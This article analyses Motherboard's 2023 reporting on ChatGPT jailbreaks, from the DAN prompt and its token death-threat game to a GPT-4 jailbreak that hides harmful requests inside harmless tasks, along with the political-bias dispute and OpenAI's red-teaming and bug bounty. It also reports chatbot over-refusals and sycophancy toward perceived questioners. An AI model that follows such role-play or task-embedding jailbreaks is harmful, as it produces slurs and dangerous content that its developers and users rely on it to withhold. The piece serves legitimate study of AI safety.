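# Motherboard's 2023 reporting on ChatGPT jailbreaks and the DAN prompt

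## What Motherboard reported about DAN and the jailbreaks that followed

In February and March 2023, Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published two articles about people getting around the rules of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. These users wrote jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The best-known jailbreak told ChatGPT to play an AI without rules called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". People soon used the name for similar prompts too.

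Fortune (2024) reported that Vice filed for bankruptcy later in 2023, that a consortium led by Fortress Investment Group bought it for $350 million, and that in February 2024 its chief executive told staff it would stop publishing on vice.com. After the sale, four of Motherboard's journalists left and founded a technology publication, 404 Media, according to TheWrap. Axios' *Vice Media partners with Savage Ventures to relaunch digital brands* (2024) reported that Vice then announced a joint venture to bring back Motherboard and its other sites.

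### Why a chatbot can produce what its developer trained it to refuse

OpenAI built ChatGPT in two stages, which it described publicly in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The first is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, including parts of the internet. From billions of sentences, the model learns grammar, many facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases in the text. Pre-training does not separate acceptable text from unacceptable text, so the model also learns in which contexts a slur is likely to be the next word.

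The second stage includes safety training. Human reviewers rate possible answers according to written guidelines, and further training on those ratings teaches the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not foresee everything users would type, so its guidelines covered a few categories, and the model had to generalise from the rated examples to everything else. Safety training makes some answers much less likely, but the model retains what it learned in pre-training. A request that looks very different from the rated examples may still draw out an answer that a direct request would not.

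ChatGPT also had filters, which separately check its input and output. *Beyond the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on ChatGPT's security risks, mentions them alongside safety training. The two together make up a chatbot's guardrails. Motherboard tended to call both "filters", although a refusal in ChatGPT's own words usually comes from the training.

### The February article

The first article, Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, was published around 7 February 2023. Its main point was that role play is the key to getting past the guardrails. A role-play prompt gives the model a character with its own rules, and ChatGPT would often stay in character even where those rules conflicted with OpenAI's. OpenAI's content policy prohibited output related to hate, self-harm, sex, violence, harassment and deception. Motherboard reported that people had used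 DAN to get ChatGPT to produce curse words, slurs and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI could not simply train the model to stop playing characters, because people also used role play for ordinary work. In the Pirate Wires article *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell pointed to a public collection of prompts that tell ChatGPT to act as a translator, a financial analyst or a tea-taster.

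DAN came from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced it to a December 2022 post by a 22-year-old college student, who gave only his first name, Walker, and went by "walkerspider" on Reddit. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, reported for Insider that Walker spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt after seeing other users build "evil" versions of the chatbot. However, *ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, credits the first version to another user, who posted on 15 December. That user offered a "Human version of DAN", which sounds like a variant of a prompt already in circulation, and the other accounts credit Walker.

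New versions followed quickly. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December and DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023. According to The Washington Post, some users found within days of Walker's post that ChatGPT refused certain questions even in character, including questions about covid-19. Others then reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the result under the next number. A user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February, and a tweet about it the next day drew nearly 7,300 likes within a day. By 7 February, Reddit also had DAN 6.0 and SAM, or "Simple DAN". Other users kept the idea but changed the name, and Motherboard found characters called PACO and Based.

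Motherboard described this as "something like an arms race" between the jailbreakers and OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment, and the evidence that it was issuing patches to block known jailbreaks was mostly that they stopped working. The inference is reasonable, since OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating the model weekly. But one prompt failing on a given day is much weaker evidence of a patch, because ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, and the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with no patch in between.

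Motherboard's March article, *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, wrongly called DAN the "earliest known jailbreak on GPT models". The AI Incident Database's *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*, a public record of such cases, starts on the day ChatGPT launched and includes a post from the following week on ways around its safety features. Motherboard's own February article had mentioned a role-play prompt that predated DAN, in which ChatGPT played a superintelligent AI assisting a villain.

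### The token threat

DAN 5.0 became famous for a threat. Under the prompt's rules, the character started with 35 tokens, lost 4 for every refusal, and would cease to exist when they ran out, which would happen at the ninth refusal. These tokens were points in a game, unrelated to the fragments of text, also called tokens, that a language model processes.

The token total existed only as text in the conversation. No part of OpenAI's software stored the 35 tokens or subtracted 4 from them, and the total affected ChatGPT's replies only because the model predicted its next words from all the text above them. In one exchange that Know Your Meme reproduces, a refusal comes first, then the words "Down to 31 tokens", then an answer from DAN. Nothing would have stopped a user from typing 20 instead of 31. Users also couldn't carry out the final penalty, because they had no means of shutting ChatGPT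 down.

SessionGloomy wrote that the token system could make ChatGPT say almost anything out of "fear", putting the word in quotation marks. Motherboard repeated the phrase in a subheading, but reminded readers that the chatbot only predicts the next word in a sentence, even if using it "often seems like coaxing a person". Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also told The Washington Post that the models find the most probable next word and are not thinking. In human writing, people whose lives are threatened often sound frightened and do as they are told. A frightened, obedient reply is therefore a plausible continuation of a death threat, and the model can produce one without anything being at stake for it. "Fear" is a fair description of the reply, but it doesn't show whether the model felt anything.

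It is also unclear how much the threat contributed. SessionGloomy had made several changes to the earlier prompts, and none of the outlets that covered DAN 5.0 reported testing it both with and without the token game. Gorrell's attempt is weak evidence against the threat's effectiveness. He got ChatGPT to sound afraid at one point, but he could not get it to break OpenAI's content policies.

### How well DAN worked

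The most alarming outputs in Vice's February article came from screenshots on Reddit and from the people who wrote the prompts. They included a list of 20 words common in racist and homophobic arguments, a statement that a strong dictatorship should replace democracy, and a story about a secret society creating a virus to control the population. Motherboard did not report producing any of these itself. A genuine screenshot is good evidence that ChatGPT produced a text once, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed first or what the user had typed earlier in the conversation.

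The second gap matters for the statement closest to the article's headline, DAN's declaration that it "fully" endorses violence and discrimination on grounds of race, gender or sexual orientation. Motherboard gave it as one of the "outrageous statements" that SessionGloomy said the prompt could elicit. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* printed the question as well: SessionGloomy had asked for a brief sentence that violates OpenAI's guidelines, and ChatGPT wrote one. The guardrails still failed, because ChatGPT should have refused. But a sentence written to meet that request is weak evidence that the jailbreak had uncovered a racist outlook, which is closer to what the headline's word "endorse" suggests.

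ChatGPT made up other outputs, as the prompts required. DAN was supposed to have an answer for everything, including things ChatGPT had no way of knowing. In the exchange that Kotaku reproduced from Walker's original post, ChatGPT first explained that it could not tell the date and time, and then, as DAN, gave a date and a time to the minute. The virus story was also fiction, written for a user who had asked for a "dangerous secret." Such text reveals no hidden knowledge, though it can mislead a reader who believes it.

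Motherboard also reported an example of bias that it did not connect with DAN, in which ChatGPT answered that a person should be tortured if they came from North Korea, Syria or Iran. The AI Incident Database lists a 2022 story by The Intercept about ChatGPT proposing the torture of Iranians, so outputs of this kind were public before DAN 5.0 existed. They are better evidence for Motherboard's claim that the model had absorbed prejudice from its training data than for any claim about the power of the DAN prompt.

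When Motherboard tried DAN, ChatGPT agreed to play the character. Motherboard then told it to give the worst word DAN knew and to reveal a government secret, and it refused both times, adding "even as DAN". The second request wasn't much of a test because ChatGPT had no government secrets to reveal, and it correctly replied that it had no access to classified information. Motherboard thought OpenAI had added filters by that Tuesday, which could explain the first refusal. Two requests on one day cannot show whether the prompt had worked better over the weekend.

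CNBC had tried a similar prompt and published its results on 6 February in *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules*. It asked for three reasons why Donald Trump was a positive role model. ChatGPT declined in its ordinary voice but answered as DAN. The same happened with a request for a violent haiku, but when CNBC asked for more violence, ChatGPT refused even as DAN. After a few questions, it seemed to return to its ordinary rules. CNBC concluded that the jailbreak "works sporadically at best". This was the most informative of the early tests, because each answer from DAN could be compared with an ordinary refusal. The successes were mild, though, since praise for a politician breaks a rule about neutrality but few people would call it dangerous.

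Gorrell, writing for Pirate Wires, had less success. ChatGPT readily took on the role but refused to help him steal candy from a gas station, even after he tried the reminders other users recommended. By his rough count, Reddit comments saying the prompt failed outnumbered those saying it worked by two to one. Kotaku wrote that ChatGPT could now "blow past" its restrictions, but it relied on other people's screenshots and reported no clear test of its own.

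These failures do not show that the guardrails were sound. Gaumond and Wittes (2023), in *It Was Smart for an AI*, written for the legal site Lawfare, tested whether ChatGPT refuses to write offensive content and reported on 1 February that it kept writing bigoted material. Some time later, Pero reported a much more serious result for Inverse in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*. Pero described watching a jailbroken ChatGPT give instructions that OpenAI's rules plainly forbid, and published a video of it, which is firmer evidence than a stranger's screenshot. According to the same article, a later version of DAN could produce what looked like malicious software but was nonsense, which is a reason for caution about judging outputs by how they look.

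Most of the headlines claimed more than the early reporting supports. DAN sometimes got ChatGPT to answer requests it would otherwise have refused, but when reporters tried it that February, it mostly failed once their requests became more serious.

### GPT-4 and the March article

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the GPT-3.5 model that DAN had targeted, on 14 March 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's "most capable and aligned model yet", where "aligned" means roughly that it behaves as its makers intend. Motherboard's second article, listed on Chloe Xiang's author page at Vice, followed later that month. Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, had found a jailbreak for GPT-4 less than two days after its release.

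Kumar disguised the harmful request as part of a different, harmless-looking task rather than using a DAN prompt, and GPT-4 produced the forbidden text while working on that task. He told Vice that developers train these models to follow instructions and be helpful, so a model that refuses a blunt request for hate speech may still try to complete a task that includes it. He said his prompts had produced arguments for deporting Mexicans and for regarding atheists as immoral, along with detailed information about self-harm.

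Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington who ran the jailbreak collection website Jailbreak Chat, told Motherboard that GPT-4 was harder to break and no longer allowed the role-play jailbreaks that had worked on GPT-3.5. Kumar agreed that some jailbreaks had become more difficult, and said that GPT-4 now gave a diplomatic answer to some prompts that had once produced a harmful one. Both men had an interest in showing that the model was breakable, so their agreement that it had improved is more believable. However, neither gave figures, and Pero later found that jailbreaks for ChatGPT still had role play in common, but did not specify which model they worked on.

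Motherboard ran Kumar's prompts a week after receiving them, and some of the answers had changed. A prompt that Kumar said had produced dangerous instructions about pills now produced advice on overcoming an addiction to them. Another answer began by saying that atheists are immoral and that people should shun them, but ended by calling for tolerance and mutual respect. Motherboard concluded that OpenAI appeared to have patched the jailbreak, and said readers could see that the responses "have been edited".

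GPT-4 writes a new answer each time it receives a prompt, so "edited" is misleading, as OpenAI had no stored text to correct. The new answers could have come from a change to the model's training or filters, or at least partly from chance. The comparison is also uneven, because Kumar reported the earlier results and Motherboard obtained the later ones itself. The better evidence for a patch is that Kumar, who knew the attack best, also found it weaker. He told Motherboard that it could no longer elicit hate speech against minority groups "that easily", "so that is great, work has been done". The answer about atheists suggests that the work was incomplete, because the jailbreak still controlled the start of the answer, even if it no longer controlled the end.

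## Why people jailbroke ChatGPT, and the quarrel over whose values its rules served

The person who wrote DAN 6.0 told Vice in February 2023 that he had "lots of reasons" for jailbreaking ChatGPT. He disliked the "sociopolitical biases" he saw in it, and said DAN made them easier to highlight. He also hoped exposing ChatGPT's failures would help programmers improve it, and wanted to remind people that there is usually an easy way around rules that restrict freedom.

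His first reason came from an argument that had started the month before. Conservatives said ChatGPT's rules favoured the political left, while Motherboard said they protected minorities from prejudice that the model had learned from the internet. DAN's answers could do little to settle this, because the prompt asked for answers that broke the rules. Giving ChatGPT matched requests without the DAN prompt is a better test, and a conservative journalist had already tried some.

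### The complaint about a double standard

In *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, staff writer Nate Hochman described his tests of the chatbot. ChatGPT refused to write a story in which Donald Trump beats Joe Biden in 2020, on the grounds that it hadn't happened. It then wrote one in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump, though that hadn't happened either. It would not write about Biden being corrupt but gave a detailed account of Trump's corruption. It rejected a story in which voter fraud cost Trump the election, but wrote at length about voter suppression costing the Democrat Stacey Abrams the 2018 governor's race in Georgia.

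Hochman objected that ChatGPT enforced a rule against misinformation on one side only. He did not claim that all the right-wing ideas he tested were correct. Comparing pairs of requests was a sensible way to look for one-sided enforcement, but he reported only one answer to each request, and some of the pairs were uneven. The two requests about corruption matched most closely, so they were his best evidence.

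Matthew Gault replied in *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone 'Woke'*, written for Vice's Motherboard. He argued that researchers had spent years trying to reduce the prejudice against minorities that such systems pick up from online text, and that blocking some outputs was part of that work. In his view, the push to the left that conservatives saw was a correction of existing bias. As an example of a chatbot without such limits, Gault cited Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and suspended after users got it to post racist and homophobic messages.

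This explains well why ChatGPT refused to use slurs, but it explains Hochman's pairs poorly, because a Clinton victory is as fictional as a Trump victory in 2020, and neither story attacks a minority. ChatGPT had also refused Hochman's request for a story about a covid-19 vaccine having side effects, which real vaccines do have. Motherboard's February article went further than Gault, claiming that ChatGPT "has simply been prevented from lying and spreading harm to marginalized communities", which does not fit Hochman's results.

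Gault also interviewed two researchers, who made different arguments. One of them, Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, did not deny that ChatGPT's rules were political. Keyes said that developers have to choose whom a system will work for and whose values it will represent, and that here the answer was apparently "not the far-right". Keyes did not know whether the disputed answers came from the underlying model or from OpenAI's efforts to prevent another Tay. Motherboard was more confident that the rules were responsible, but had no evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations.

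Arthur Holland Michel, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council, called the evidence for a "woke" ChatGPT anecdotal. People can keep questioning a chatbot until it confirms what they already believe, so this was a fair criticism of most of the screenshots in circulation. But more systematic evidence was beginning to appear. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a preprint from the same month in which researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation".

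Michel also worried that the complaint would distract people from systems that harm disadvantaged groups. Gault pointed to facial recognition, which police use to identify suspects and which had flagged innocent Black men several times. A wrongful arrest is worse than a chatbot declining to write a story. That is a reason to give facial recognition more attention, but it isn't evidence about whether ChatGPT leaned left.

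Motherboard made the same comparison more angrily in the Vice opinion piece *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word*. Users had invented a scenario in which ChatGPT could prevent a nuclear apocalypse only by using a racist slur, or by letting someone else use it, and ChatGPT refused. Elon Musk called this "concerning". The commentator Ben Shapiro argued it is plainly bad to put avoiding a slur ahead of saving millions of people. Motherboard answered that no chatbot will ever be in that position, and that asking one to say a slur reveals more about the person asking.

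Shapiro was right that the answer was bad moral reasoning, and it would be bad even if the scenario could never occur, since people ask chatbots for moral advice. But it was weak evidence of a political outlook, because safety training that penalises slurs in ordinary conversations, with no examples of extreme exceptions, could produce the same refusal in a model with no political slant.

### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

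Hochman answered Gault in National Review on the day Gault's article appeared. He accused Gault of mocking the complaint while admitting that it was true. He read Gault as saying that AI had once been biased against the right people and that researchers were now biasing it against the wrong ones. This was partly fair, because Gault defended blocking some outputs and quoted Keyes on the far right. But a developer can block racist text without favouring Democrats over Republicans, and Gault had conceded only that developers blocked such text.

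Keyes had said that nobody can build anything without making political choices. Hochman agreed, writing that AI systems are "incapable of being truly neutral on values". Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also accepted that neutrality is impossible, but he complained in USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) that OpenAI had "overcorrected". Keyes's sharpest criticism was of people who believe technology can be free of values, so it doesn't apply to Hochman or Denton.

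A chatbot can still be even-handed, meaning it treats similar requests from the left and the right alike. Even-handedness is itself a value, but researchers can measure it, unlike perfect neutrality. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reported such measurements for each of its models since February 2025, using pairs of prompts on the same topic. Hochman used a rough version of this method two years earlier.

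Most later measurements have found some lean to the left. Harrison (2025) described a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. OpenAI tested its own models in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions, covering each of 100 topics from five political angles, and had one of its models score the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1. The scoring covered five faults:

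- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Unjustified refusals, Hochman's main complaint, were rare. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the objectivity of the answers the most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure is less reassuring because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics. It also relies on OpenAI's own definition of bias and on a grader that was one of the models being tested.

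Newer research supports a version of Michel's warning. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the questioner said about themselves. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that such tests partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that most of the eight openly available models it tested leaned left and libertarian on average, but that the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the result. A reliable test therefore has to vary its questions and the apparent identity of the questioner, so a handful of screenshots isn't enough.

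The slant also differs between companies and countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises a study of about 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which deviated on migration, crime and gender.

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to recommend a candidate in each of 479 American elections, and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), reports that when the models chose a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 1,082 times out of 1,111 and Grok picked the Republican 952 times out of 1,038. Each model also refused hundreds of times. The counts measure how consistently the models leaned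 when they chose, but a small preference can produce a one-sided count if it decides every close call. The results also depended on the set-up. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three attempts in 441 of the 479 elections.

Convovo had used the software developers' interface, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the test therefore didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, said he later jailbroke both apps with simple prompts and got recommendations that largely matched the earlier ones. This was close to what DAN 6.0's author had wanted to do, and it was better evidence than a DAN screenshot because Parikh could compare the jailbroken answers with those he had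 got without a jailbreak.

### Who should choose the values

Since Hochman thought neutrality was impossible, he wanted a "serious, open, and democratic discussion" about which values developers should build in. His main example was ChatGPT's statement that transgender women are women. He cited Pew Research Center polls showing that the share of Americans who said sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman rose from 54% in 2017 to 60% in 2022. He argued that OpenAI was treating an ongoing political dispute as if one side had already won.

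The example was a good one, because people who agree on all the biological facts can still disagree about that sentence. But majority opinion is an awkward standard for a chatbot. ChatGPT has users in many countries with different majorities, and a majority can be wrong about a factual question. Hochman's polls are a better reason for ChatGPT to describe both positions than to adopt the more popular one.

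Alex Albert, the student who ran Jailbreak Chat, told Vice in March that he was worried about a future model whose values the public could not discern, because AI companies had decided them "behind the closed doors". He did not think GPT-4 saying bad words was the real problem. He asked why OpenAI should get to determine what the model can say, and wanted the company to state its values specifically and take more public input. Hochman had asked for much the same two months earlier. Motherboard ridiculed the conservative complaint but treated Albert's sympathetically, though Albert was not asking for more right-wing answers.

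OpenAI has since consulted more widely. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations across the political spectrum, as well as settings that let people adjust ChatGPT's tone. The sessions let outsiders give their views, but OpenAI still makes the decisions.

The US government has tried to settle part of this quarrel. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), under which federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Among its examples is a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which closely resembles the slur scenario of 2023. Developers may still build in ideological judgments if users ask for them or can readily find out about them, and a company can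 comply with that rule by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results. This comes close to the transparency Albert wanted, although the disclosure is to government buyers and need not be public.

The order's definition of neutrality is disputed because its only example of an ideological dogma is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Vought (2025), the White House budget director, left that example out when he restated the principle for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He told agencies to write both of the order's principles into new contracts, obtain basic documents about each model, and update their purchasing policies by March 2026. His instructions expire after two years unless the budget director extends them.

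In July 2026 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy that went beyond government purchases. The draft warned that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a chatbot's output for undisclosed ideological aims. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) replied for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government must not make itself the arbiter of truth. An opinion piece in The New Republic agreed that chatbots lean left by the available measures, but objected that the Trump administration would decide what counts as "ideological".

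This is Hochman's worry with the sides reversed. An elected government has a claim to speak for the public that OpenAI lacks, but it also has a direct interest in what chatbots tell voters about it. That makes disclosure rules easier to defend than neutrality rules, since they let users judge a model's slant without requiring officials to decide which slant is correct.

### From angry users to amateur testers

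Motherboard's account of the jailbreakers changed within weeks. In February it wrote that jailbreaking was part of a pattern of use by people "dissatisfied by the moderation", citing conservatives' attempts to make ChatGPT produce the slur. In March it described a community that tested each new GPT model and saw itself as fighting OpenAI's growing secrecy.

OpenAI had given Motherboard a reason for the new emphasis by releasing GPT-4 without disclosing its training data, training method or architecture. Motherboard had also spoken to two named computer science students instead of an anonymous Reddit user. The outputs had changed much less. Helping programmers wasn't a new motive either, since DAN 6.0's author had already listed it among the reasons given in February. Neither article included a survey of jailbreakers, and the change in tone is poor evidence that the people or their motives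 had changed.

Some of them also did it for fun. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg that Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. He also used jailbreaks to imitate Ernest Hemingway, because he thought the results were closer to Hemingway's concise style. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed Albert in a Silicon Valley tradition that goes back to the people who hacked phone systems in the 1950s. She considered most of what she saw playful, but warned that others could use the same methods less playfully.

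Albert argued that publishing jailbreaks would bring in more testers, who would find more faults. Visitors to Jailbreak Chat could add their own prompts and vote on how well others worked. Vaibhav Kumar, who had jailbroken GPT-4 within two days, told Vice that a jailbreak might do little damage in 2023, but that the harm could multiply as models reached more people and controlled more software. He also wanted models to carry warnings so that parents could decide whether their children should use them.

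Their argument for testing is stronger than their argument for publishing. A developer can't fix faults until someone finds them, and even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called "democratized red teaming" one reason for releasing its models, as Metz noted. But a public list of jailbreaks ranked by effectiveness is as convenient for someone who wants dangerous instructions as it is for OpenAI. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how quickly the developer patches the listed prompts and how many people misuse them first, and neither Albert nor his critics had figures for either. Kumar's proposal, a bug bounty, would avoid some of the risk because OpenAI would pay outsiders to report jailbreaks privately.

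## How OpenAI responded to the reports and the jailbreaks

OpenAI declined to comment to Motherboard on DAN and did not answer its questions about the GPT-4 jailbreak. It also declined to comment on DAN for a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It gave Motherboard a fuller answer only when a reporter found that ChatGPT could produce descriptions of child sexual abuse, sometimes without the user asking for them.

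An OpenAI spokesperson first asked for more context to pass on to the safety team. The company then told Vice in writing that its policies prohibit such content and that it trains its systems not to create it. It added that it released ChatGPT partly "to learn from real-world use" and so build safer systems.

Some evidence supports this argument. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, that it had used data from earlier models to make GPT-4 less vulnerable to jailbreaks. That fits Alex Albert's observation that role-play jailbreaks from GPT-3.5 no longer worked. But learning from real-world use means that some users run into a fault before the developer has fixed it, and in this case OpenAI had to ask a journalist how the fault came about.

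### The post of 16 February 2023

OpenAI gave a longer public response in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published about nine days after Motherboard's article on DAN. In the post, OpenAI addressed complaints about answers that users found politically biased or offensive, but didn't mention DAN or jailbreaks. It accepted that many of these complaints were valid, which was more than Motherboard had conceded.

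Most of the post explains how human reviewers shape the model by rating sample answers. OpenAI gave them some direct instructions, such as not to complete requests for illegal content, and some that left more to their judgement, such as to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. It met the reviewers weekly to answer their questions. OpenAI also published the part of the guidelines on political topics, which told reviewers not to favour any political group. It described any biases that still emerged as "bugs, not features".

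This plausibly explains the uneven refusals that Nate Hochman had found. Reviewers could teach a model to refuse a story about Trump winning but write one about Clinton winning, even if no one intended a rule against conservatives. But Hochman's complaint was about what ChatGPT did, so it stands even if the double standard was unintended. OpenAI also acknowledged that reviewers could be a source of bias and said it was working on a way to share demographic information about them.

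OpenAI then made three commitments. It would improve the default behaviour of ChatGPT, which sometimes refused too much and sometimes too little. It would let users customise the chatbot, even to produce answers that OpenAI strongly disagreed with. And it would seek public input on the defaults and the limits of customisation. OpenAI wanted some limits because a chatbot without any could help malicious users or "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It wrote that if it set all the limits by itself, it would fail its commitment to avoid an "undue concentration of power".

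These commitments partly met the demands Albert made a month later, when he asked OpenAI to state its values and take more public input. However, OpenAI promised only to consult the public, and the post did nothing about the secrecy that angered the jailbreakers in March.

Inverse quotes Sam Altman telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that "the whole reason" for jailbreaking was that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give users enough control. The more OpenAI solved that problem, he said, the less need there would be for jailbreaks.

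Vice noted that the DAN prompt could make ChatGPT funnier, for instance by having it swear while answering a simple sum, and a setting for tone could do the same. But no setting OpenAI was likely to offer would satisfy people who wanted racist arguments or instructions for a crime, or those who, like Albert, enjoyed getting past a refusal for its own sake.

### What the 82% figure measured

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5. It was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, according to the report, and followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. On a separate set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

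Part of the improvement came from using GPT-4 to help train itself. A copy of the model used rules written by people to classify answers, for example as proper refusals, evasive refusals, disallowed content or safe replies. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The second reward was necessary because a model could avoid disallowed content by refusing everything, which would make it useless.

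The 82% is a relative reduction. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40 out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered about 7. OpenAI measured this in its own tests, using prompts meant to draw out each kind of forbidden content. Classifiers and people judged the answers. OpenAI called the prompts "a challenging set", so they were probably not all blunt requests.

A fixed set of prompts, even a challenging one, is a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker can keep rewriting a prompt until it works and then post it for thousands of others to use. A model could refuse nearly every prompt in OpenAI's set and still answer most forbidden questions when someone adds the right jailbreak. To measure that weakness, researchers need the attack success rate, the share of forbidden questions a model answers when someone uses a jailbreak. They also need to test jailbreaks written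 after the model's training, since the developer may have trained it to refuse older ones.

Shortly after giving the 82% figure, OpenAI wrote that bad behaviour was now harder to elicit but that "doing so is still possible", and that jailbreaks still existed. It did not claim that the figure showed resistance to jailbreaks. Its example was a hostile system message, which misuses the standing instructions developers write to customise the model. Customisation could therefore give people a new way to jailbreak the model, even if it removed some people's reasons for doing so. OpenAI recommended monitoring for abuse and improving models quickly after release. Vaibhav Kumar's GPT-4 jailbreak is consistent with both the 82% figure and OpenAI's warning.

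### Why a red-team member wanted more than red-teaming

OpenAI had also red-teamed GPT-4 before release, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. Their work led to some fixes. For example, after one expert got an early version to explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home, OpenAI collected more training data to teach the model to refuse such requests. The version released in March refused the same request.

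Kumar told Vice that OpenAI needed to be more open about red-teaming and take it more seriously. He suggested a bug bounty or a larger red team with people from more varied backgrounds and jobs. At the time, OpenAI accepted bug reports but paid nothing for them.

OpenAI had already admitted that its choice of experts was narrow. It had picked people for their research or experience, so they tended to have higher degrees or industry jobs and ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought this probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. The history of DAN supports Kumar on this point, since its author was a college student.

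Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who had been on the red team, called red-teaming "incredibly important" in a tweet that Motherboard quoted, but said he was increasingly concerned that it was "far from sufficient". He explained in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that traditional red-teaming mostly protects the system under attack, whereas GPT-4 could also harm things outside it, such as public institutions and people's trust in them.

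Ovadya therefore proposed "violet teaming", in which people use the technology to defend what it might damage. Developers would give them access before releasing a model widely so that they could, for example, build tools to detect fraud or manipulation. This was a larger request than Kumar's bug bounty, which would find more faults in a model but would not prepare the public for a model that works as intended. Ovadya also wanted a representative sample of the people affected to decide where the guardrails should be, which was more specific than OpenAI's promise of public input.

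### The 2023 bug bounty

OpenAI soon set up a bug bounty, but it didn't pay for the faults Kumar had been finding. In March Greg Brockman had replied to one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks that the company was considering a bounty or a network of red-teamers. On 11 April OpenAI (2023) announced rewards from $200 for minor security flaws to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program* reported that OpenAI rewarded 14 reports on the first day, with an average payment of $1,287.50. The rules excluded jailbreaks and other ways of getting a model to say bad things.

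TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes OpenAI's reason for not paying for such problems, that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". They often needed substantial research, so OpenAI asked people to report them on a separate form. OpenAI would still pay if a model's output created a security problem that the company could verify directly.

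Jailbreaks do differ from ordinary software bugs. In March OpenAI had shut ChatGPT down after a bug let some users see other people's conversations. Engineers can find the cause of a bug like that, fix it and check that it has gone. A jailbreak works because the model has generalised badly from its training, and blocking one wording may leave many others that work. DAN had gone through at least six numbered versions in under two months, and if OpenAI had paid a bounty for each, it would have learned much the same thing every time.

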